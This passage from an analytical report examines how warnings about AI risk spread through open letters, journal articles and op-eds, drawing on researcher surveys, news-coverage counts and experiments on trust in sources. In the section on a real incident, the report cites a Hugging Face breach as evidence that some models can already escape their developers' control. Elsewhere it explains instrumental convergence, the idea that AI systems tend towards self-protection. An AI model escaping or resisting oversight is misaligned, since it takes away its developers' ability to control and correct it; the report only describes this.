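Even knowing exactly how many people were eligible to sign would not reveal how many disagreed. Those who did not sign may have opposed the statement, but they may also have missed it, feared for their jobs, disliked one phrase or been on holiday. Pacing the Frontier gained 190 signatures in the five days after its release, so at least that many people who had not signed on the first day supported it. If every signatory supported the statement, the signature count sets only a minimum, so true support could be anywhere from 25 to 100 per cent among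 5,000 eligible people, or from 6 to 100 per cent among 20,000.

The number of signatories of an academic letter can be roughly compared with the number of researchers in the field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, counted 165,226 people who wrote AI-related papers posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The 400 or so signatories of the containment letter would be about a quarter of 1 per cent of that number. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the letter, because many of those researchers only apply AI in other fields, and the organisers cannot have approached more than a small part of them. Even so, the letter cannot be treated as a measure of what AI researchers in general think, though its drafters could reasonably claim that 400 informed people shared their concern.

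### What surveys of AI researchers add

A survey starts with a list of people to ask, so it has a denominator, and it also counts those who disagree. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, invited 99,516 of the authors they had found and analysed 4,260 responses. Field, then on a research fellowship in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed the field several times since 2016 and questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. In its *FAQ*, the group defends its methods and compares them with the London team's.

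| Survey | Responses | Response rate | What researchers were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | The probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Half said 5 per cent or more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June and July 2024 | 4,260 | 4.3% of those invited | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3 per cent named existential risk |
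| Field, 2025 | 111 | 10% | Whether "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77 per cent agreed |

Most of the apparent contradiction between these results comes from the questions. O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name their single greatest worry in their own words, then sorted the answers into some fifty categories. No category got more than 11 per cent. The largest was malicious use, and a separate category for alignment and control got 4 per cent. The team treats the 3 per cent for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that extreme risks receive. That figure is good evidence that few researchers put extinction first, but it does not show that the other 97 per cent dismiss it. Similarly, only 7 per cent worried most about jobs, which does not mean that the rest think unemployment unimportant.

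AI Impacts asked researchers for a probability, which has the opposite weakness. People who would never have mentioned extinction have to put a number on it, and zero may seem overconfident. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, includes an objection to this framing, and O'Donovan and colleagues add that it treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even the lowest figure suggests that more than a handful of campaigners take the risk seriously.

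In Field's survey, 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, and many signatories told Struckman and Kupiec something similar. A letter's list of names cannot show which signatories are worried and which think the worry is overdone but useful.

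A professorship in AI does not guarantee that a signatory, or a sceptic, has studied the arguments about extinction. In the same survey, 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. This is the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as protecting themselves, and it is a basic part of the argument for extreme risk. The AI safety researchers knew such ideas better but were somewhat less familiar with harder concepts from ordinary machine learning. The least concerned respondents knew the safety arguments least, which Field takes as a reason to explain them better. But concern may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

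Nonresponse limits all of these surveys. About 85 of the 1,090 people Field wrote to (8 per cent) are known to have agreed that researchers should be concerned. Some 2 per cent were neutral or disagreed, and the opinions of the other 90 per cent are unknown. A survey is still better evidence of opinion than a letter, because busy people ignore surveys for many reasons unrelated to AI risk, whereas people who disagree with a letter will nearly always leave it unsigned. But people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. AI Impacts points out that it took steps against this bias and had a much higher response rate than O'Donovan and colleagues in London, who, it adds, left out a fifth of their completed questionnaires. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they used only responses with a clear record of consent. AI Impacts has the stronger argument about sampling,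 although 85 per cent of the people it approached did not take part either.

There is less evidence about researchers' views on the pace of development, the subject of most of the letters. Tech Brew (2025) reported from the London survey that four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two results do not establish a trend, because rejecting the fastest possible pace is a much milder position than wanting a slowdown, and the surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers. A shift in opinion towards a slowdown would still be natural, since the London team finished its fieldwork two years before the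 Hugging Face breach.

The phrase "slowing or stopping" also covers people who would disagree over any actual text. It could include an engineer who wants an extra month of testing before each release and someone who, like Yudkowsky, wants an indefinite worldwide ban. If Wildeford is right that most signatories of Pacing the Frontier don't want a pause, they might not belong in that majority.

Letters have one advantage over surveys as evidence of opinion. Answering an anonymous questionnaire carries no risk, while an employee who publicly signs a statement about their employer's main product takes some risk, and so probably cares about the issue. A letter's organisers could get both kinds of evidence by also putting its exact wording to a random sample of researchers and publishing how many agreed, disagreed and did not reply.

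## Who each channel reaches

Publishers rarely release readership figures for a single text, so most evidence on who reads these warnings is indirect and comes from citations, signature totals, counts of news stories and subscriber numbers.

### The 2024 Science paper

The 2024 Science paper by Bengio and colleagues had 232 citations two years after publication, according to its Hebrew University page. The count comes from Scopus, which mainly covers academic publications, and is high for a four-page opinion piece. Academic papers take months to appear, so most of these citations must date from well after the article had left the news.

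A citation doesn't show agreement, though, because an author may cite the article to dispute it, or mention it in an opening paragraph just to show that some scientists are worried. Scopus also covers few government documents, so its count misses most use by officials. Attention scores partly fill that gap. Companies such as Altmetric calculate them by adding up mentions in news stories, blogs, policy documents and social media, weighting some kinds more than others. A high score means many people reported on or posted about an article, but they may not have read it, and ridicule counts as much as praise.

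Two press offices brought the Science article to reporters, who had already given the preprint what the Vector Institute called "significant media attention". The journal's publisher, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), wrote a release that appears on Scimex, an Australian website that supplies journalists with research news. The Scimex page, *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, mentions an embargo, so reporters probably saw the article before publication. The University of Oxford's release quoted Russell as saying, "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies", a line unlikely to have suited the journal.

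AAAS misstated the article's main demand in its press release, writing "at least one-third of their budgets" instead of a third of AI research budgets. For a company like Google, a third of the whole budget would be a much larger sum. A reporter could easily have copied the mistake, and readers would have had good reason to think the scientists unreasonable.

People without a subscription to Science can still read the article, because AAAS allowed Bengio and colleagues to post their own version online for personal use. Tsinghua University in Beijing, where three of the authors work, published a full Chinese translation alongside the English on its school of public policy's website. Officials are more likely to come across it there than in an American journal.

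The Chinese text of Bengio and colleagues keeps the warning about extinction and the one-third share of research budgets, but is weaker on some points of regulation. It changes the statement that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable AI systems to one that they must be prepared to "manage" it. It also omits whistleblower protections and incident reporting, the first two items in the English list of things regulators should require. The abstract becomes stronger, because "Researchers have warned of extreme risks from AI" turns into a statement that researchers have all warned of them, which is wrong. These may be slips, and anyone who reads English can check them on the same page, but people who rely on the Chinese are reading a somewhat different set of proposals.

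### Signatures over time

The pause letter collected nearly all its signatures while it was in the news. It had more than 30,000 by September 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and gained fewer than 2,000 in the almost three years after that. The superintelligence statement kept gaining signatures for longer. It had over 50,000 signatories when a Center for AI Safety newsletter covered it in late 2025, and more than twice as many by August 2026.

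A signature is better evidence that someone saw a text than a citation is that someone read it carefully, because the signatory at least found the page and filled in a form. But the number of signatures leaves out readers who didn't sign, and it depends on how many people the organisers can reach without help from the press. The Future of Life Institute advertises a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers, but a letter it published in February 2024 with the Elders, a group of former world leaders, had only 2,672 signatures. That letter covered climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. It called on heads of government to show more long-term leadership, and the small number of signatures doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to reach them.

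Some officials read an open letter before the public does because the organisers ask them to sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister, along with at least four researchers at Chinese institutions. The organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so the statement reached both politicians fairly directly. Their signatures don't show how many of their colleagues read it.

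The Future of Life Institute tried to reach officials with a separate paper of policy recommendations, "Policymaking in the Pause", which it published three weeks after the date on the pause letter. It also offered the letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese. The letter's page lists no Chinese version, which is odd because the proposed pause was meant to "include all key actors".

### How much news the letters made

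Aguirre (2024) recalled in *The Pause Letter*, a review for the institute that organised the letter, that it "made headlines around the world". It did, but headlines vary greatly in prominence. Two months after the letter, a writer for CNN's media newsletter complained that news organisations had treated the extinction statement as "just another headline", and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. The writer gave no figures and plainly thought the subject deserved far more coverage, but the complaint is useful as a report from inside the news industry the day after the statement came out.

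The letters also competed for attention with a lot of other AI news. Chatbots were getting as much coverage in 2023 as Bitcoin had in 2021, according to data in the Columbia Journalism Review.

For a University of Nottingham blog post, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a newspaper database on 8 June 2023 for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". The search found over 2,000 in English-language news since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, with a clear rise from around 2017. These numbers almost certainly understate the coverage. Neither the extinction statement nor the main text of the pause letter contains that phrase, so the search would have missed a story that only quoted one of them.

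In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos avoided that problem by sorting articles by meaning. They gathered English-language news about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the articles that reported harm and classify them. An article could fall into several categories.

| Type of harm | Share of 16,312 articles |
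|---|---|
| Harm to society, such as lost jobs and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights issues, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Effects on people's thinking and emotions | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and incitement to violence | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Existential risk therefore appeared in about 1,180 articles. Both of the big letters of 2023 fall within the period, so they evidently did not make extinction a dominant theme of AI news. The share was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), and highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 per cent. The model made mistakes, and the researchers kept only categories in which it found at least 70 per cent of the cases human readers had identified. An error of that size could change the exact figures but hardly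 close the gap between 7 and 50 per cent.

These shares don't measure the effect of any particular letter, because the team classified articles by type of harm, not by what prompted them. Some of the 1,180 articles may report the pause letter, while others may be about a film, a company dispute or a politician's speech. To isolate a letter's effect, a researcher would need to count the stories that name it and compare coverage in the weeks before and after its publication.

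Paywalls also distort the counts. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 26 per cent of the articles they had identified. In a related study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos retrieved 17.5 per cent, and named paywalls and sign-up pages among the reasons they could not get the rest. The counts therefore lean towards free news and probably miss much of what investors, executives and senior officials read.

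### Op-eds in front of and behind a paywall

Yudkowsky's article in Time was easy for almost anyone to access. When it appeared in March 2023, visitors to the magazine's website could open four articles before they had to pay, according to Press Gazette, and Time dropped the paywall on 1 June. Time claimed to reach more than 105 million people in 2023 and 120 million by April 2026, the 2026 figure coming from a press release by the Indian conglomerate Reliance, *TIME to Bring TIME100 Next to India for the First Time* (2026). These totals cover all of the company's platforms and include people who want its annual list of influential figures but would never open an article on AI. The 1.3 million print and 250,000 digital subscribers that Press Gazette reported in 2023 are a better guide to the magazine's regular readers, though most of them may have skipped the article too.

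Hogarth's essay in the Financial Times was behind a much stricter paywall. The newspaper had 1.48 million paying readers in 2024, 1.35 million of them digital subscribers (Tobitt, 2026). In January 2026 a standard digital subscription cost £468 a year, the highest price in a comparison by Press Gazette (2026). People who pay that much, or whose employers do, are more likely than average to work in finance, business or government. Hogarth probably had far fewer readers than Yudkowsky, but a larger share of them could influence AI companies.

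An argument behind a paywall can still reach non-subscribers when others quote it. Nerlich associated the word "alignment" with car tyres when starting to draft the Nottingham blog post. The finished post explains AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a long quotation from Hogarth's Financial Times essay. The post was free to read, so a count of Financial Times subscribers would miss some of the people the essay's argument reached.

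Op-eds can also reach people in their own language. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, found 74 opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. Only 11 were mainly about long-term risk, the category that included threats to human existence. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of those 11, and one mathematician wrote or co-wrote four. So a single academic can account for a large share of the opinion articles about extreme AI risk in a country's leading newspapers.

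The same readers also see the opposing case within days. On 18 February 2023 Göteborgs-Posten, a Gothenburg daily, ran an article accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another, titled (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a co-author of the Swedish study, helped write the second article, and her colleagues classified it for the study. Journals can also publish replies, but seldom within a week.

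### Four texts for different readers, 2014 and 2015

Between May 2014 and July 2015, Stuart Russell wrote or signed four texts about the dangers of AI. Hawking and Tegmark joined him on all but the one in Nature. The claims and demands varied with the intended readers.

| Text | Main readers | Tone | Central claim | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed in the Independent, May 2014 | General public | Alarmed | Creating AI that surpasses people could be the biggest event in human history, and the last | Serious research on the risks |
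| Research-priorities letter, January 2015 | AI researchers | Hopeful | AI could bring great benefits if researchers avoid the pitfalls | More work on making AI reliable and beneficial |
| Russell's contribution to Nature, May 2015 | Scientists in all fields | Urgent | Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own are years away, not decades | That AI researchers take a position on such weapons |
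| Autonomous-weapons letter, July 2015 | AI researchers, governments and the press | Grave | An arms race would make these weapons cheap and widespread | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons |

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek began their op-ed with Transcendence, a Hollywood film about AI that had just come out. In the passage Nerlich quotes, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". The film's release gave an opinion editor a reason to run the piece that week, and gave readers who knew no computer science a familiar starting point.

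The Future of Life Institute took a different approach in its January letter, which it wanted working AI researchers to sign. The letter praised the field's progress and did not mention extinction. The institute attached a longer document listing research problems in computer science, law and economics. Researchers who found the op-ed overwrought could sign this letter without embarrassment, and some could find ideas for their next project in the attached document.

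Russell was one of four researchers who each wrote a short piece on the ethics of AI for Nature. He wrote about lethal autonomous weapons rather than superintelligence. Diplomats were then discussing these weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva, and he wanted his colleagues to take a position on them, as physicists had on nuclear weapons and biologists on biological weapons. Two months later, they could do so by signing the open letter on autonomous weapons. More than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the time the Sunday Times reported on it on 2 August.

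The op-ed made the most frightening claim of the four but called only for research, while the weapons letter addressed a narrower danger and called for a ban. The difference makes sense because in 2014 nobody knew what a law against losing control of AI would contain, whereas governments already had treaties against particular weapons and a forum for negotiating another.

Newspaper readers may not have noticed how carefully the scientists had separated these subjects. Nerlich's survey of British coverage doesn't mention the January letter, perhaps because a friendly text about research priorities was not very newsworthy or because reports of it did not use the phrase "existential risk". Nerlich discusses the weapons letter alongside Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", which was not part of the letter. Similarly, when Elon Musk and 115 other specialists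 called for a ban on autonomous weapons in August 2017, the Guardian reminded readers, in a report quoted by Nerlich, that Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat.

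## Whether readers trust the source

Most readers can't check an argument about AI, so they may judge the people and institutions behind it instead. They may trust a journal opinion piece because of the journal's name and the suggestion of peer review, an open letter because of the number and fame of its signatories, and an op-ed because of the newspaper's standing. They can also consider whether the writers are experts and whether they have something to gain. Researchers have tested most of these influences on trust, though usually on subjects other than AI. They have mostly found that the source matters less than what the text says, except when readers see the source as a political opponent.

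People say they value qualities that are a little more typical of journal pieces than of open letters or op-eds. For *State of the facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC asked 1,036 US adults what matters in information they consider factual. An explanation of how the information was gathered was extremely or very important to 71 per cent, more than one viewpoint to 63 per cent, and the absence of opinions to 56 per cent. All three channels publish opinion, but a journal piece has references, and Science tells Policy Forum authors to acknowledge other views. Only 21 per cent said it was important that they agreed with the information. Few people would admit to preferring information they agree with, so experiments are a better guide than this kind of question.

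### One text, different labels

The simplest way to test whether a source matters is to keep the text the same and change only the label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

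The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised it about one point less than those with the human-expert label. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI label did almost exactly as well as no label, so the words "policy expert" added only about one point. Disbelief can't explain the small effect, because 89 per cent of the people who saw the human-expert label believed it.

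The test made it hard for a label to have an effect, however, because the researchers had asked GPT-4o for messages that used evidence and expert endorsement, so every group read about experts in the text itself. The supposed author also had no name, university or prize, whereas open letters rely on names like Geoffrey Hinton's. But many readers may not recognize the names of scientists who are famous among researchers. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, a study of how Americans see scientists, cites evidence that the public is largely unable to name any living scientist. A reporter's description of Hinton as a Nobel laureate probably gives most readers more reason to trust him than his name does.

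Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied a topic closer to AI warnings. They gave most of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's effect on the environment, either favourable or unfavourable, from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The unfavourable text lowered the rating by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. The favourable text raised it by 20.4 and 20.7 points respectively. Among the many outcomes the researchers measured, the source affected only people's preference for AI-enabled fridges.

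The news outlet in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups could assume that there was research behind the claim. The experiment is therefore a weak test of trust in scientists, but it is useful for comparing channels. Most people hear about a Science article or an open letter from a reporter, and a warning seems to lose little force when a reporter relays it.

A publisher's name may also matter less than editors hope. In *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) showed headlines to nearly 7,000 Americans and varied how visible the publisher was. The publisher's visibility made little difference to how accurate people thought the headlines were. An op-ed gives readers much more to judge by than a headline does, so the newspaper's name probably affects who sees the article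 more than whether they believe it.

### How a journal can lose trust

Nature endorsed Joe Biden for US president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment on how this could affect the journal's reputation, run with 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about Nature's new page design. Both messages described Nature as one of the most prestigious peer-reviewed journals in the world.

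Nature's prestige did little to protect readers' trust in it. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in Nature's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and psychologists usually call a change of 0.8 large.) Zhang then offered everyone articles about vaccines and new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters who had read about page design instead, 37 per cent asked for Nature's article, and reading about the endorsement reduced that share by 14 percentage points. It also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by about 0.15 standard deviations. Biden supporters trusted Nature only slightly more after reading about the endorsement, and there was little evidence that it improved anyone's opinion of Biden.

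Zhang also showed participants a statement, under Nature's name, that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement were about as likely to believe the statement as those who had not. Many of them had probably made up their minds about climate scientists years earlier. Still, readers can evidently think much less of a journal without changing their view of a particular claim in it, so a survey of trust in Science or Nature would be a poor substitute for testing an actual warning.

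A Policy Forum calling for AI licences is much less provocative than a presidential endorsement, and Zhang warns against assuming that other statements by journals would have the same effect. Surprise seems to have contributed to the loss of trust, which was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure Nature had made one. Journals that regularly publish policy opinions, and label them clearly, may therefore risk less trust with each one.

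### Agreement among experts

Organisers collect signatures partly to show that experts agree. The main experiments on telling people that experts agree are about climate change and health, where researchers can say fairly precisely how many experts hold a view.

Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) studied 10,527 people in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Reading that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change brought people's estimates of that agreement closer to the truth by 0.47 standard deviations. It strengthened their belief in climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and did not directly increase support for public action.

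Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022) got a more practical result in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*. They surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors and found that 90 per cent trusted the Covid vaccines, while the most common guess among 2,101 members of the public was that 50 per cent did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted through the nine months of the study. The advice was easy to follow and came from a profession people already consult, which may be why it worked better than the climate message.

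Hearing that experts agree also changes what people think of the experts. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, found that Americans used the climate consensus to judge climate scientists, especially their skill. These judgements accounted for up to about 40 per cent of the consensus message's effect on belief in climate change.

A letter about extreme AI risk could not honestly claim that 90 or 97 per cent of researchers agree. The closest equivalent is the AI Impacts finding that half of the researchers who answered put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Some readers would find that alarming, and others would notice that the other half gave a lower figure. The climate and vaccine results therefore can't be applied to AI letters, which also usually report the number of signatories rather than the share of the field that agrees.

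A count of names can change what people think experts believe, even when it is poor evidence. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, ran an experiment with 2,167 Americans. Some saw a petition, signed by more than 31,000 people with science degrees, denying that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. Very few signatories had any background in climate science, but people who saw the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement by 9 percentage points. Learning of the 97 per cent consensus raised the estimate by about 20 points, but the two effects nearly cancelled out among people who saw both messages.

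The pause letter has almost the same number of signatures. Many of its leading signatories are AI experts, but a reader who sees only the total could easily draw a similar mistaken conclusion about what the field believes.

### Scientists who ask for a policy

Scientists often worry that they will lose the public's trust if they call for a policy. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this in an experiment with over 1,200 American adults, which one of the team describes in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* (The Conversation). Each participant read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a plain report of a finding to calls for particular policies.

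Wilson lost credibility only in the version that called for more nuclear power stations. A call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants was just as specific but did not hurt Wilson's credibility, and none of the posts changed trust in climate scientists as a group. The loss seems to have come from the unpopularity of nuclear power rather than from advocacy itself. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), a press release about the experiment, the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result but cautioned that it was not "a green light" for scientists to say whatever they like.

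In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues extended the question to flu, marijuana and severe weather, and compared scientists who backed controversial solutions with those who backed uncontroversial ones. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) interpreted the two American experiments as showing that advocacy harms credibility only when a scientist supports a very specific or highly controversial policy. In their own experiment, 996 Dutch adults read an article by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. One version gave only the facts, while in the other the professor also urged readers to remove their tiles and described doing so at home.

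Readers rated the professor who urged them to act as slightly more credible, mainly because that professor seemed more caring, although every group's average score was between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. People with little concern about climate change tended to trust this version a bit less than the neutral one. The advice did not make more readers feel they should do something about their gardens. Van Sebille and colleagues also varied the illustration and found that a scientific bar chart made the professor no more credible than a stock photo did. This is some evidence against the idea that a journal article gains trust just by looking scientific.

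AI proposals cover a much wider range than garden advice. Licensing the most powerful systems is probably closer to the carbon limits in Kotcher's experiment, while Yudkowsky's readiness to use airstrikes is more extreme than anything Wilson proposed. A researcher who signs a letter asking for general caution should therefore be at little risk of losing credibility.

The earlier research that van Sebille and colleagues review suggests two more risks. Rabinovich and colleagues found that a persuasive tone reduced trust in scientists when readers had expected information, but not when the scientists were open about their aims. This matters most for journals, whose readers can easily mistake an opinion piece for a research report. Attari and colleagues found that a climate scientist with a large personal carbon footprint lost much credibility. The closest AI equivalent is a company researcher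 who warns about the systems they build, although readers might also give them credit for speaking against their employer's interests.

### How Americans see AI scientists

AI researchers start with less public trust than climate scientists do. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, put the same 13 statements about scientists to national samples of 1,500 to 1,700 US adults. The scores below run from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

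| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Their work benefits me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Americans rated AI scientists nearly as competent as scientists in general but much less trustworthy. Walter and colleagues emphasise unintended consequences, on which AI scientists got their lowest score. AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points there and by slightly more, 0.59 points, on trustworthiness. Readers who think AI research has unintended consequences already accept part of a warning about AI, but they have less reason to trust an AI researcher who delivers it.

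It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind. "AI scientists" could mean engineers at OpenAI or university critics like Stuart Russell, and readers might trust Russell more because he does not work at an AI company. The survey measured opinion of the profession as a whole and did not test how people react to individual scientists.

Liberals and conservatives disagree much less about AI scientists than about climate scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, averaged across all 13 statements. The difference was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. Dror Walter said in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

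The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults, found a clear party difference over regulation by the summer of 2026. Majorities of both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was 80 per cent among Democrats and 58 per cent among Republicans. The gap was about the same as in the spring. People can disagree about regulation without disagreeing about scientists, so Walter's conclusion may still hold.

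### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of tests of messages about AI risk, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

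In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

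These findings are suggestive, but Engagious gives too little information to treat them as an experiment. It does not report the number of participants, the dial scores or the name of a sponsor. The report reads like advice to a campaign for AI safety rules, and whoever paid for it may well have wanted such advice. Engagious also made two other changes to the script between the rounds, either of which could have helped. It acknowledged that the dangers sound like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

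The tests also do not show that conservatives distrust scientists' warnings, because participants heard about three company leaders, whom they could suspect of commercial motives, and not about Hinton or Yoshua Bengio. The groups supported six specific rules, including a duty to report incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An author who wants such a rule may not need to persuade every reader that extinction is possible.

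An actual incident can also answer objections that a list of names cannot. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the extinction statement. About 23 per cent didn't accept that AI would cause extinction, and others thought it was not yet a threat. More signatures would give them no new facts about AI, but the Hugging Face breach is direct evidence that some models can already escape their developers' control.

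### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment in which readers saw the same AI warning as a journal piece, a letter and an op-ed. The closest may be one that Meijuan Zhang (2026) describes in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each read an imitation post from the social network Weibo about a risk of AI. The post was attributed to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. Participants rated its credibility and their own fear of AI.

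Zhang has made the data public, but the description gives no results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences, of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Judging by the label experiments in the United States, the real differences may be much smaller.

The missing experiment could use the passage on licensing and halting exceptionally capable AI systems from the 2024 Science paper. Researchers could randomly assign participants to read it as part of a Science article, as a letter with a list of signatories, or as an op-ed by one of the paper's authors in a named newspaper. Other participants would read the passage without any source, or read something unrelated. Comparing each channel with the unlabelled passage would show what the source adds, and comparing the unlabelled passage with the unrelated text would show the effect of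 the argument alone. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards which versions were invented.

The researchers should ask participants how expert, honest and independent the source seems. They should ask separately how likely participants think an AI catastrophe is and whether governments should license powerful systems. The Nature experiment shows why the two sets of questions should be separate. The researchers should also offer participants the full text to see who opens it, and repeat the questions a month later.

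The sample would have to be large. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 500 people per label, which gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 3 points out of 100. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting 1.5 points would take about 2,000 people per group, or 10,000 for all five groups. About as many took part in the 27-country climate experiment. Comparing how liberals and conservatives respond would take even more people.

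Giving everyone the same passage would isolate the effect of the source, but it would hide real differences between the channels, such as length. The researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with complete texts and with news stories about them. They could also vary the number of signatories from one to 30,000 and tell participants whether any signatories work for AI companies. Legislators' advisers would need a separate study, since an ordinary online panel includes hardly any of them.

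## Whether the warnings change opinion

To test whether op-eds change minds, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, showed five op-eds to members of the public and four of the five to people who work in or around politics. None was about AI, but the experiment is still the best guide to what an op-ed can do, because the researchers used real articles, assigned them at random and questioned the readers again weeks later.

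### Five op-eds, followed for a month

All five op-eds took libertarian positions. Four were by scholars at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that employed two of the researchers and paid the participants. Cato let the researchers publish whatever they found.

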